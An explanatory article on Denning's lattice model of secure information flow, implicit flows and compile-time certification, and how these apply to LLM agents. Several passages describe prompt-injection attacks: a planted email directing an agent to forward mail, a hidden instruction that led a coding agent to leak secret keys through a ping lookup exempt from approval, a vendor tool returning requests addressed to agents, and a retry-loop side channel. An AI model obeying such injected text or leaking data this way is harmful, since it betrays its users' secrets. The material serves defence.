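# Denning's lattice model of secure information flow and its limits when applied to generative models

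## Security labels and generative models: the background

Information flow control is the branch of computer security that deals with where data goes after a program has read it. It gives each piece of data a label, or security class, that records how secret or how trustworthy the data is, and it restricts how data may flow between classes. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) set out the standard theory. Her model has five components: the objects that hold data, the processes that move it, the security classes, a rule for combining classes and a rule for which class may flow into which. Denning was thinking of programs that copy files, assign values to variables and send messages. Since 2025, several research groups have applied the model to software built around large language models, which read documents and emails and then write text or take actions.

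### Access control and flow control

Most computers protect data with access control. The owner of a file lists who may open it, and the operating system checks the list whenever a program tries to read the file. This check does not cover what the program does with the contents afterwards.

Ravi Sandhu gives a simple case in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993). Tom owns a file named Private, which Dick may read and Harry may not. Dick copies its contents into a new file, Copy-of-Private. Because Dick created the copy, he can let anyone read it, so he can give Harry the contents of Private even though Harry still cannot open the original file.

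This can happen even if Dick is loyal. In Sandhu's second version, Harry gives Dick a text editor that works as Dick expects but also secretly copies the secret file and grants Harry the right to read the copy. The editor runs with Dick's permissions, so it is allowed to read the secret file and to write a file that Harry can open. Both steps pass the access check, so Harry can read the secret.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) had already described the general difficulty of ensuring that a service program cannot pass a customer's data to the program's owner. The program might write the data to a file in the owner's directory, send it in a message, or keep it in memory until the owner calls the program. Less obviously, it could encode a few bits in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine so that another program could read the data from the slowdowns.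 A leak usually leaves the customer no evidence, unlike a computing error, which leaves a wrong answer.

A stricter access list does not solve this. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that the owner would have to admit only programs that will not leak the data, and access control cannot identify those programs. Similarly, encryption protects data in transit but gives no assurance about the receiving program once it has decrypted the data. Denning criticized the systems of the 1970s for controlling immediate access while ignoring the information-flow paths that a set of access rights creates.

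Under flow control, the restrictions on data also apply to copies of it. Suppose that Private carries the label "secret", that Tom and Dick have secret clearance, and that Harry has none. A program running at the secret level may read secret files but may write only to files labelled secret or higher. When Harry's editor makes its copy, the copy is therefore also secret, and Harry's programs cannot read it. If Dick runs the editor at the unclassified level, it cannot open Private. Nobody has to inspect the editor's code, because the rule treats anything a process writes as possibly containing anything it has read.

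Sandhu describes the limits of this protection. Labels only separate one class from another, so they would not keep Private from Harry if he had secret clearance too. They also do not block covert channels, such as Lampson's machine load, which Denning explicitly excluded from her model.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Confidentiality means keeping secrets from unauthorized readers, and integrity means keeping untrusted data from affecting trusted results. In Sandhu's payroll example, confidentiality stops an employee from finding out the boss's salary, and integrity stops the employee from changing their own. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes confidentiality labels as recording who may observe a piece of data and integrity labels as recording which sources influenced it.

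Sabelfeld and Myers credit Kenneth Biba with the observation that one mechanism can enforce both confidentiality and integrity. A confidentiality rule allows public data into a secret file but keeps secret data out of a public one. Similarly, an integrity rule allows trusted data into an untrusted file but keeps untrusted data out of a trusted one. For example, copying a figure from the company ledger onto a page of rumours does no damage, but copying a rumour into the ledger makes the ledger unreliable.

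Data may move up a secrecy scale with "secret" at the top, and down an integrity scale with "trusted" at the top. Sandhu notes that the choice of top and bottom is only a convention. If "untrusted" is at the top of the integrity scale instead, data may move only upward on both scales.

The parallel is incomplete because a system can damage integrity without any outside influence, by computing incorrectly. Sabelfeld and Myers therefore think that strong integrity would require a proof that the program is correct. A "trusted" label on a result means that only trusted sources went into it, and the result can still be wrong. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) makes the same reservation about language models, which can misread a user's intentions even when every input is trustworthy.

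### Partial orders and least upper bounds

With two labels, public and secret, anything a program computes from secret data is also secret. Larger sets of labels need an order to determine the label of combined data. Sandhu's example is a personnel database that holds salary and medical information, which gives four labels: neither, salary only, medical only, and both. In the diagram, data may flow upward along the lines.

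```
          {salary, medical}
            /           \
      {salary}        {medical}
            \           /
                 { }
```

The empty set at the bottom is the label for public data. Data may flow from one label to another when the second set contains everything in the first. Public data may go anywhere, and salary data may go into a file labelled {salary, medical}. Neither {salary} nor {medical} is higher than the other, so data with one of these labels may not go into a file with the other.

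Mathematicians call such an arrangement a partial order because the relation "may flow to" has three properties. Every label may flow to itself. If A may flow to B and B may flow to C, then A may flow to C. If two labels may each flow to the other, they are the same label. The word "partial" allows for pairs like {salary} and {medical}, where neither label may flow to the other. The military scale from unclassified to top secret has no such pairs, so it is a total order.

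Suppose a program prints each employee's pay next to their days of sick leave. The printout needs a label to which both inputs may flow, called an upper bound of {salary} and {medical}. Here the only one is {salary, medical}. If the database also held educational records, {salary, medical, education} would be an upper bound too, but it would needlessly exclude readers cleared for only salary and medical data. The least upper bound is the one that may flow to all the others, so it restricts the result no more than the inputs require. Denning calls it the join and writes it ⊕. When labels are sets of this kind, the join is their union.

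Some partial orders lack least upper bounds. For example, if an organisation's only labels are {salary}, {medical}, {salary, medical, education} and {salary, medical, criminal}, a printout containing salary and medical data could go under either of the last two. Neither is below the other, so {salary} and {medical} have no least upper bound. Sandhu shows that adding the missing classes always fixes this. Here they are {salary, medical}, a bottom class and a top class. The result is a lattice, a partial order in which any two classes have a unique least upper bound and a unique greatest lower bound (the highest class that may flow to both).

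Confidentiality and integrity together produce a lattice of the same diamond shape. Costa and colleagues pair public or secret with trusted or untrusted. Public, trusted data is at the bottom and secret, untrusted data at the top, with the two mixed cases on either side. If a program combines a secret design document from a trusted source with a page from the public web, the result is secret and untrusted. It must not go to the public, and it must not steer an action that calls for trusted input. *SPA* (2026), which describes a system for agents that keep data from one request to the next, leaves trusted data at the top of its scale and so needs two operations:

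(c₁, i₁) combined with (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊕ c₂, i₁ ⊗ i₂)

Here c is a confidentiality class, i is an integrity class, and ⊗ is the greatest lower bound. Combining sources raises confidentiality and lowers integrity.

### Model calls

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for", where the network assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software around the network draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The whole process is a model call, and the starting text is the context. The context usually contains the developer's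 instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents that the software has added.

Every earlier token can affect the next one, whether it comes from the developer's instructions, an attached document or the model's own output. It is much harder to establish whether a particular sentence did make a difference. In an ordinary program, anyone can see that the statement `c := a + b` uses a and b but not d. A model call has a single input in which all the sources are already mixed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating these sources inside a model as an open research problem.

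The cautious approach is to label the output with the join of all the labels in the context, which Costa and colleagues do by default. They call this method sound but possibly too conservative. It can lead to label creep, the spread of restrictive labels to data that did not need them.

### Agents, tools and prompt injection

An agent is a language model that can call tools and act on the results. A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that searches the web, reads a file or sends an email. The developer describes the available tools in the context, and the model then outputs either an answer or a request, in a fixed format, to run a specific tool with specific arguments. Costa and colleagues describe a loop in which the surrounding application decides whether to run the tool. If it does, it adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model produces a final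 answer.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something outside the agent. For information flow, these categories overlap, because retrieving information can also send information out. When an agent requests a web page, the server receives the full address, which can contain anything the model has put there.

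Tools also let outsiders add text to a model's context. Costa and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. An attacker's email among them contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in a model's input to make the model follow their instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through something the agent reads, like this email, and direct when the attacker can add to the user's own input.

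Older software has a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no such boundary and only predicts the next token from the text so far. He therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to limit what a system can do after a successful attack.

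Prompt injection is a failure of integrity that often leads to a failure of confidentiality. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reviews eleven real attacks on agents and finds a breach of secure information flow in every one. In one, a hidden instruction in a code file led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read secret keys from a settings file and pass them to ping, a command that tests whether a remote computer is reachable. Ping first looks up the computer's address, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server. The agent again had permission to take each step. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but ping was exempt.

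A prompt injection can come from a company the user has good reason to deal with. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer found in early December that routine queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool were returning a request, written in English and addressed to AI agents, for the computer's login name and public internet address, the agent's model, and the agent's instructions. The company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop returning such prompts. There is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate, which shows where the text came from but not whether an agent should act on it.

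Developers commonly confine agents with fixed lists of permitted files and websites, which is again access control. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flowsh* that fetching a public web page is normally harmless but leaks data if the address contains confidential information, so a list that always allows the site is insecure and one that always blocks it is too strict. The other common safeguard is to ask the user, but the paper cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests and look less carefully as the requests increase. With labels, the system can allow the fetch until confidential data enters the context, then block it or ask the user.

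### Copying and generating

Harry's text editor produces an exact copy of Private, and anyone who searches the copy for a sentence from the original will find it. If Dick instead gives the file to a language model and asks for a note to Harry, the note may quote the file, summarise it without repeating a single phrase, consist only of the word "yes" in answer to a question about Tom's plans, or deal with another matter and use nothing from the file. The "yes" conveys at most one bit, but that may be all Harry wanted to know. Under the cautious labelling rule, all four possible notes are secret, including the unrelated one, while a search for matching text would find only the first.

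## The 1976 model and why its classes form a lattice

Denning writes her model as (N, P, SC, ⊕, →). The first three components describe a computer system, and the other two define its security policy.

### The five components

N is the set of objects, meaning anything that can hold information, such as files or, in a finer analysis, individual program variables. Users can also count as objects, since they receive information. P is the set of processes, the running programs that move information between objects. SC is the set of security classes. Every object has a class, and a process may also have one, based on either its owner's clearance or the classes of the data it has had access to.

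The operator ⊕ gives the class of a result computed from two inputs. The order and grouping of the inputs do not affect the resulting class, so the operator extends to any number of inputs. The flow relation → is written A → B when the policy permits information in class A to flow into class B.

A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that → forbids. Suppose a program applies a function f to objects a₁, …, aₙ, which have classes A₁, …, Aₙ, and puts the result into an object b of class B. The operation is secure if

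A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B

If this condition fails under static binding, the system must refuse the operation, because the class of b never changes. Under dynamic binding, the class of b varies with its contents, so the system can raise it until the condition holds. Denning thought that a system could not rely on dynamic binding alone. If users' classes also rose with what they received, an unclassified user could gain a top secret clearance by reading top secret data. Changing a class can also leak information. When a file's class rises, users with lower clearances lose access to it, so a program could signal "0" by making a particular file disappear from their view.

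Both kinds of binding appear in software for language models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents in which a conversation with a model is a dynamically bound object. Its label is the upper bound of the labels of all the messages the program has sent, and the model's response takes the same label. Once a program has sent a secret document, every later response in that conversation is secret, even an answer about the weather. A function that sends email outside the company can have a fixed requirement that its data be public, and the program stops if the response has a higher label.

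### Four assumptions

Denning derives the lattice from four assumptions about the classes. Her main argument for them is that a policy should be consistent, so if it permits a computation, it should also permit every flow the computation causes. Otherwise a program could carry out a forbidden operation as a series of permitted ones.

The first assumption is that → is a partial order. Every class may flow to itself because the statement `a := a` changes nothing and is obviously secure. For transitivity, consider two assignments in a row:

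```
b := a;
c := b
```

Suppose variables a, b and c belong to classes A, B and C, and the policy permits A → B and B → C. A program can then run `b := a` followed by `c := b`, which gives c the value of a. Forbidding the direct assignment `c := a` would protect nothing, so the flow relation should be transitive. Transitivity also lets a system check operations one at a time, because a sequence of secure operations is itself secure. Antisymmetry, which treats two classes that may flow to each other as the same class, only removes duplicates.

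The second assumption, that the number of classes is finite, holds for any practical system. The third is that there is a lowest class L, whose information may flow to every other class. L can contain constants, such as the number 1, or be empty. Sandhu adds the example of the operating system's version number, which programs may need in order to work correctly.

The fourth assumption is that ⊕ gives the least upper bound. To show that it must give an upper bound, Denning imagines a policy that permits `c := a + b` but forbids `c := a`. A program could set b to 0 and run the addition, which would copy a into c. A policy must therefore let each input flow wherever the result may flow.

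To show that the bound must be the least one, she supposes that A and B may each flow to a class C, and takes three objects c, c1 and c2 in that class:

```
c1 := a;
c2 := b;
c := c1 * c2
```

The first two lines are secure because A → C and B → C. The third multiplies two values already in class C and stores the product in C. Since c now holds information from both a and b, the policy must also permit A ⊕ B → C. The argument depends on the assumption that combining two values from one class produces a result in that class, which is questionable when facts reveal more together than separately.

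Any upper bound would be enough for secrecy alone. *Examples of Lattices in Computer Security Models*, a note in the US National Security Agency's *Cryptologic Quarterly*, gives preventing overclassification as the reason for choosing the least upper bound.

These assumptions also guarantee a greatest lower bound, which Denning writes ⊗. A ⊗ B is the join of all the classes that may flow to both A and B. There is always at least one such class, L. The join of all the classes is the highest class, H, which can also be empty.

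The two operators reduce the number of comparisons a system has to make. To check whether several inputs may flow into b, the system can join their classes and compare the result with B. To check whether a may flow into several objects, it can compare A with the greatest lower bound of their classes. For example, an email to ten people needs only one comparison, between the class of the message and the greatest lower bound of the ten clearances.

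### Two examples

The simplest useful lattice has two classes, low and high. Information may flow within each class and from low to high, but not from high to low. The join is low only when both inputs are low:

| ⊕ | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | High |
| **High** | High | High |

If a payroll program multiplies a confidential salary by a public exchange rate, the result is high. The program may save it in a high file, but saving it in a low file would violate the security condition.

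Denning's richer example is a database with medical, financial and criminal records. The classes are the eight subsets of {medical, financial, criminal}. The order and the join work as in Sandhu's personnel database, and the greatest lower bound of two classes is their intersection.

Suppose an insurer's program computes a risk score from a diagnosis and a list of debts:

{medical} ⊕ {financial} = {medical, financial}

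The program may store the score in an object of that class or in one labelled {medical, financial, criminal}. It may not store the score in an object labelled {medical, criminal}, because that label lacks the financial property. If the insurer wants to send one message to two employees, one cleared for {medical, financial} and the other for {medical, criminal}, the message may include the diagnosis but not the score, because the intersection of their clearances is {medical}.

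Each additional property doubles the number of subsets, although an organisation may need only a few. Sandhu cites a lattice based on military practice, with four levels of secrecy and eight categories. These allow 1,024 combinations, but the lattice uses only 21.

### Many classes, but yes-or-no propagation

A "binary" flow model can mean one that has only two classes, like the low/high lattice, or one that treats each flow as either present or absent. Denning's model is binary in the second sense, however many classes it has. In the medical database, a complete copy of a patient's file has the label {medical}, and so does a one-word answer to whether the patient is over 60. Extra classes distinguish kinds of secrets, or how serious they are, but not how much of a secret an object contains. Combining secret and public data always gives secret data, however little of it is secret.

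Cohen (1977), in *Information Transmission in Computational Systems*, explicitly makes the same choice. He notes that copying a 16-bit variable transmits 16 bits if all its values are equally likely, but his definition of flow, strong dependency, covers only whether any information can pass. An object b strongly depends on a if there are two starting states, differing only in the value of a, from which the same operations leave different values in b. Both a full copy and an operation that reveals a single bit meet this definition.

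### Which effects count as flows

Denning defines information as flowing between two classes whenever data in one affects the value of data in the other. Her model covers only flows from operations that transfer information between objects, such as copying, assignment, input and output, passing parameters and sending messages, and implicit flows, which arise when a condition determines which operation a program performs. It excludes covert channels such as machine load, although they fit the definition.

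Denning's model covers calls to a generative model. The surrounding software passes a context to the generative model and receives a response, so information flows from the context to the response whether the response quotes a document, translates it or states a decision based on it.

The call can have other observable effects, such as how long it takes or whether a security check then stops the program. Denning describes a program that deliberately commits x security violations, where x is a confidential number, so that its owner can read x from the record of aborted operations. Garby and colleagues describe a similar gap in CaMeL, a system that protects agents against prompt injection. CaMeL tracks labels inside an interpreter, but an ordinary retry loop runs outside it and can detect whether the policy blocked an attempt. An attacker could extract a secret one bit at a time by repeating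 suitable attempts.

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for their language, meaning that changes to high inputs do not change low outputs. Their version still lets a secret affect whether a program finishes, so a single run can leak a little information. The proof also does not cover response times.

### One join for every function

In Denning's model, the class of a result depends on the classes of the inputs but not on the function that combines them. She argues that the class would otherwise be ambiguous, because different functions can produce the same value from the same inputs. For example, if sums were secret and products were public, 2 + 2 would be secret and 2 × 2 would be public, although both equal 4.

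The disadvantage is that the join rule gives some results labels they do not need. Cohen considers the statement `b := a div 20`, where `div` is whole-number division. If `a` is known to be between 0 and 19, `b` is always 0 and reveals nothing about `a`, but the join rule still gives `b` the class of `a`. Cohen can rule out this flow because he analyzes what an operation computes, whereas most researchers at the time analyzed how it was written.

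He also gives a short program in which following flows from step to step produces a false alarm:

```
if q then m := a;
if not q then b := m
```

If q is true, the first line copies a into m, and the second line does nothing. If q is false, the second line copies m into b, but m has received nothing from a. Information can flow from a to m and from m to b, but never from a to b. A system that checks the two lines separately will still require A → B. Cohen notes that Denning recognized this possibility in her earlier work.

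Denning maintains that using a single join for all functions loses no generality, because "an appropriate set of processes" can simulate a rule that depends on the function. She refers to her 1975 doctoral thesis for the details. The 1976 paper does not describe the construction, but its outline can be inferred. A function that ignores b can run in a process that never reads b, so the ordinary rule gives its result only the class of a. A function whose result deserves a higher class can run in a process with that class, which then becomes part of the join.

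A result that deserves a lower class than its inputs, such as an average of many salaries, is harder to handle because the process that computes it would need permission to break the ordinary flow rule. Sandhu describes such a sanitizing process, which may receive high information and release low information even though no direct flow from high to low is allowed. He treats it as an exception outside the lattice because it violates transitivity.

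All these arrangements require someone to know in advance which function a process will compute, and to ensure that it computes nothing else. This is feasible for a payroll program. But a language model can translate, summarise or answer a question with the same network, and the text in its context determines which it does. Prompt injection can change the task during the call, so naming a process "translator" does not ensure that it will only translate.

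Also, no program text shows which inputs a particular response used. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, note that this depends on the input values and on what the model generates, so they assess each call after it has happened. They studied calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories. In these calls, programs insert values such as a user's question or a retrieved document into a prompt. Between 12% and 14% of these inputs did not reach the output, because the model ignored them, lacked the context to use them or refused the request. A rule that depended on the function could, in principle, omit their labels.

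This figure uses a looser standard than Cohen's strong dependency. Xu and colleagues count an input as reaching the output if the output visibly reflects the input's content or a decision based on it. Ruling out strong dependency requires showing that no possible value of the input could change the output, which is hard for a model that attends at least slightly to every input. An exact simulation of Denning's function-dependent rule would therefore exempt few of the inputs a model receives, while a practical approximation would sometimes remove a label the output should carry.

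The simulation is more promising when the surrounding program controls what the model reads. Garby and colleagues give an example in which a model extracts postcodes from three addresses. The program makes a temporary copy of the conversation for each address, so the model processes each one without the others in its context. Each result therefore needs only the labels of its own address and the shared instructions. This follows from the program's structure, so nobody has to know how the model uses its context.

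Ignoring the function also makes a proof more general. Garby and colleagues give every response the label of its whole conversation, so their proof, which the proof assistant Lean has checked, does not depend on how the model behaves. It applies even when the model writes code that the agent then runs. A rule that relied on the model ignoring certain inputs would lose this generality.

### Whether a lattice is necessary

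Denning's four assumptions exclude some reasonable policies. For instance, an organisation might keep several classes completely separate, with no class that may receive information from two of them. *On the Derivation of Lattice Structured Information Flow Policies* (Denning, Denning and Graham, 1976) shows how to turn any finite, reflexive and transitive policy into a lattice without changing which flows it permits between the original classes.

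Their method replaces each class x with f(x), the set of all classes that may flow into x, and orders these sets by inclusion. If x may flow to y, then by transitivity everything that may flow to x may also flow to y, so f(x) is contained in f(y). Conversely, x belongs to f(x) because every class may flow to itself. If f(x) is contained in f(y), then x also belongs to f(y), which means x may flow to y. The new order therefore permits the same flows as the old one. Classes that may all flow to one another get the same set, which removes the duplicates.

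Some pairs of sets may still lack a least upper bound. The method adds the empty set at the bottom and the set of all classes at the top. For each pair without a least upper bound, it then adds the intersection of all the sets that contain both. This process ends because a finite set of classes has finitely many subsets.

The report gives an example with ten classes, numbered 0 to 9. Classes 5, 6 and 7 may flow to one another, so the method merges them into one. Classes 0 and 1 may both flow to 3 and to 4, but neither 3 nor 4 may flow to the other, so the method inserts a new class {0, 1} below 3 and 4. It adds only four classes in total, including the top and bottom.

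Logrippo (2025), in *Security theory for data flow and access control*, argues that these additions are unnecessary and sometimes harmful. He calls them void labels because they belong to no person, file or other entity in the original system. In one of his examples, two analysis centres in a company receive the same sales data but must not see each other's results. A lattice must have a class that can receive both centres' results, which Logrippo considers a violation of the company's policy.

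He also objects to the work of maintaining a lattice. Part of a lattice may not be a lattice, and the union of two separate lattices is not one, so a reorganisation or merger can require new classes. In networks of vehicles, the permitted connections may change many times per second. Denning and colleagues expected most systems to need to convert their policy to a lattice only once, but acknowledged that a more efficient method would be useful where policies changed often. The agent system *SPA* fits this expectation, since each deployment defines its two lattices and the system validates them at startup.

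Logrippo instead labels each entity with the names of all the entities whose data can reach it. Data may move from x to y if the label of x is contained in the label of y. These labels are essentially the sets f(x) from the 1976 report, without the classes that complete the lattice. Logrippo is right that they are enough to check transfers between entities with fixed labels.

His objection about conflicts of interest is weaker, because an empty class gives nobody access to anything. The two analysis centres still cannot receive each other's results after the conversion. The company's policy is at risk only if someone assigns a person to the new class, or if the policy forbids any program from combining the results. If the policy forbids combining them, the company would need an additional rule to block it.

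The missing classes matter more when a system has to label new data. Suppose a language model writes a report from documents in classes 0 and 1 of the ten-class example. Without the class {0, 1}, the system might put the report in class 3. Readers in class 4 then couldn't see the report, even though they are allowed to see all the source documents.

A system could instead label the report with the set of its sources and check every source before each transfer. Unions of these sets would then serve as joins, even if nobody had defined the lattice in advance. Logrippo allows that specific applications may need unique joins, and labelling the output of a model call is one such application. Garby and colleagues require joins, a lowest label and a highest label, but not greatest lower bounds. Denning's derivation shows that these requirements already guarantee greatest lower bounds when the set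 of labels is finite.

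## How the model finds flows inside a program

Denning's security condition compares the class of a result with the class of the object that receives it. To apply the condition, a system must find every operation that moves information. Copying and arithmetic are easy to find, but a program can also transmit a value by using it to determine which statements run.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, give this example:

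```
y := 1;
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

Suppose x is either 0 or 1. If x is 0, the second line sets y to 0. If x is 1, the program skips that assignment and y stays at 1. Either way, y ends up equal to x, even though the program only assigns constants to y.

An assignment such as `y := x` causes an explicit flow, because it transfers the value of x to y, whatever that value is. An implicit flow from x to y occurs when x determines whether an assignment to y takes place. A single statement can cause both kinds, as in Denning's example `if a = 0 then b := c`. The explicit flow from c to b happens only if a is 0, but the implicit flow from a to b always happens, because someone who finds that b has not changed also learns something about a.

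Implicit flows can carry more than one bit. A loop can copy a whole secret number by testing each of its binary digits in turn. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* describes a similar leak through an array, a numbered row of variables. The program fills the array with zeros, writes a 1 at the position given by the secret, and then searches for the 1. Denning and Denning's rules therefore require the classes of both the position and the stored value to flow into the class of the array.

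### Fenton's Data Mark Machine

In the early 1970s J. S. Fenton, at the University of Cambridge, designed the Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer that could check implicit flows as a program ran. It stores a security class with each memory location and with the program counter, the register that holds the position of the next instruction. The program counter's class, written p, records the classes of the decisions that led to the current step.

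The machine works as follows:

1. When the program enters a conditional statement that tests a variable c of class C, the machine saves the current p on a stack and replaces it with p ⊕ C.
2. Before a statement writes a value computed from a₁, …, aₙ into b, the machine checks that A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ ⊕ p → B. If the check fails, it skips the statement.
3. When the program leaves the conditional, the machine takes the saved class off the stack and restores p to it.

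The stack handles nested conditionals. If a program tests a financial record and then, inside that branch, a medical one, p rises from { } to {financial} and then to {financial, medical}. It returns to {financial} after the inner conditional and to { } after the outer one.

Now suppose that x in the earlier example is high and y is low, and that neither class can change. When x is 0, the program enters the branch and p becomes high. The constant 0 is low, but its join with p is high, so the machine skips `y := 0`. When x is 1, the program never reaches that assignment. In both cases y remains 1, so its value reveals nothing about x. Fenton proved that with static binding the machine never needs to check an assignment that does not run. A high branch cannot change a low variable, so the variable's value does not depend on whether the branch runs. This result assumes that nobody can see a record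 of the skipped statements.

Giving each process a single class, as in Sandhu's text editor example, also covers implicit flows and requires no knowledge of the program's structure. However, it blocks low outputs even when they depend only on low inputs. Fenton's machine, by contrast, can write to low variables again as soon as the program leaves a high branch.

### A program that copies a secret into a low variable

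Fenton's machine can be adapted to dynamic binding. Instead of skipping a write that fails the check, it raises the class of b to A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ ⊕ p. Fenton himself proposed a short program that defeats this version:

```
b := false;  c := false;
if not a then c := true;
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose a is high. The constants are low, so b and c start low.

| After | If a is true | If a is false |
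|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | b = false, low; c = false, low | b = false, low; c = false, low |
| Line 2 | c = false, low | c = true, high |
| Line 3 | b = true, low | b = false, low |

When a is true, the program skips the assignment in line 2, so c remains low. Line 3 then tests a low variable, so p stays low and the program sets b to true with a low label. When a is false, line 2 sets c to true and raises its label to high. Line 3 then tests a high variable, but the test fails, so the machine never updates the label of b. In both cases b ends up equal to a, with a low label.

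The machine changes a label only when an assignment runs, but here the secret leaks through assignments that do not run. The label of c also depends on a, so a low label on c indicates that a is true. Denning found the same fault in two other designs, the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system and Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, even though neither ever lowers the class of a running process. An attacker can put line 2 in one process and line 3 in another that runs afterwards. The second process starts with its own class and has no record of the condition tested in the first.

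Fenton, and separately Gat and Saal, proposed treating variables as local to a conditional if their labels rise inside it. When the conditional ends, the machine restores their old values and labels. In the example, c is always false and low after line 2, so line 3 always sets b to true. This prevents the leak, but a variable that started low can no longer carry a result out of a high branch.

Denning's own repair corrects the label without changing the result. Before the program runs, the compiler, which translates the program's text into machine instructions, works out which variables each conditional might change. At the end of the conditional, it inserts an instruction that raises those variables' labels, whether or not the assignments ran. Then c is high after line 2 in both cases, and b, which still equals a, is high after line 3.

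*Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) describes a later method, the no-sensitive-upgrade check, which instead halts a program when it tries to update a public variable inside a branch that depends on private data. Fenton's program would halt at `c := true` if a were false, and finish if a were true. The check therefore protects the value of b, but anyone who can see whether the program finished still learns a. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues object that the check also halts programs that never use the variable again. Austin and Flanagan's more permissive version marks the variable as "partially leaked" and lets the program continue, but may halt it later.

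### Certifying a program before it runs

Denning's repair needs the compiler to analyze the program before it runs. Denning and Denning go further and have the compiler do all the security checks. The programmer declares a fixed security class for every variable and file, and the compiler certifies the program only if every statement passes the checks.

The class of an expression is the join of the classes of its variables, and constants have the lowest class, L. An assignment passes if the class of the expression may flow into the class of the variable. The compiler also gives each statement a class, which is the greatest lower bound of the classes of everything the statement writes to. For a conditional or a loop, the compiler checks that the class of the condition may flow into the class of the body. This one check covers the implicit flows from the condition to everything the body writes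 to.

The paper certifies a program that reads 100 pairs of values and adds up some of them. Here it is with the names changed to suit a payroll:

```
 1  i := 1;  count := 0;  total := 0;
 2  while i <= 100 do begin
 3      input flag from list;
 4      output flag to log;
 5      input pay from salaries;
 6      if flag then begin
 7          count := count + 1;
 8          total := total + pay end;
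 9      i := i + 1 end;
10  output count, total, total/count to report
```

The variables `pay` and `total` and the files `salaries` and `report` are high, and everything else is low. In the table below, each name stands for the class of that variable or file. The checks appear in the order the compiler makes them, so the checks for lines 6 and 2 come after those for their bodies.

| Line | Required flow | Classes |
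|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → i; 0 → count; 0 → total | L → L; L → L; L → H |
| 3 | list → flag | L → L |
| 4 | flag → log | L → L |
| 5 | salaries → pay | H → H |
| 7 | count ⊕ 1 → count | L → L |
| 8 | total ⊕ pay → total | H → H |
| 6 | flag → count ⊗ total | L → L |
| 9 | i ⊕ 1 → i | L → L |
| 2 | i ⊕ 100 → flag ⊗ log ⊗ pay ⊗ count ⊗ total ⊗ i | L → L |
| 10 | count ⊕ total → report | H → H |

Every check passes, so the compiler certifies the program. Suppose the programmer changes line 6 to `if pay > 5000`. Lines 7 and 8 still pass, since no assignment has changed. But the condition is now high and the body writes to `count`, which is low, so line 6 requires H → L and fails. The compiler correctly rejects the program, because `count` would reveal how many employees earn more than 5,000.

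Denning and Denning prove by induction on the number of statements that the compiler certifies a program only if it is secure. A program with one assignment, input or output is secure if it passes the compiler's check, because that check is the security condition. A sequence of secure statements is secure because the flow relation is transitive. A conditional or loop is secure if its body is secure and its condition is allowed to flow into everything the body writes.

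The checks do not slow the program while it runs, and a certified program cannot leak data by deliberately committing violations. Some run-time support is still necessary. For example, a statement that writes beyond the end of an array could change another variable, a flow that the compiler's analysis would miss, so the compiler must add code that checks the array index.

Errors can also create branches that do not appear in the program's text. Denning and Denning describe a loop that repeatedly adds a confidential number x to a high variable and writes a low counter to a low file. All the assignments pass the compiler's check. Eventually the sum becomes too large for the machine to store, and the machine stops the program. Dividing the largest number the machine can store by the last counter in the file gives approximately x. They propose disabling all such interruptions except those the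 programmer has written code to handle, so that the compiler can check that code like any other.

In *Filament*, Ching, Zhou and Zhang (2026) implement this method as a library for the programming language Rust, without changing the compiler. Programmers attach labels to the types of variables and mark sensitive branches with a construct called `pc_block!`, which tracks the program-counter label. Cocoon, an earlier Rust library, confines secret values to special blocks and forbids most changes to outside data there. When Ching and colleagues rewrote Cocoon's four example applications with Filament, they could remove 12 operations that had lowered a label or bypassed the checks.

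Smith's practical reason for using a lattice is that it lets the compiler infer variables' classes efficiently. Programmers would rather declare the classes of a few important variables and let the compiler infer the rest. If the classes form an arbitrary partial order instead, the inference problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

### Specified flows and performed flows

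Ideally the compiler would reject a program only if some execution really caused a forbidden flow. Denning and Denning show that no procedure can decide this for every program. Their example is:

```
if f(x) halts then y := 0
```

Here f can be any computation, and information flows from x to y only if f(x) can halt. A procedure that could always determine whether the flow occurs could therefore also determine whether an arbitrary computation halts. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

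The compiler therefore checks the flows that a program specifies, meaning those that its statements could cause if they ran. For the statement above, it simply requires that x may flow to y. This is easy to check, but it produces false alarms:

```
if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z
```

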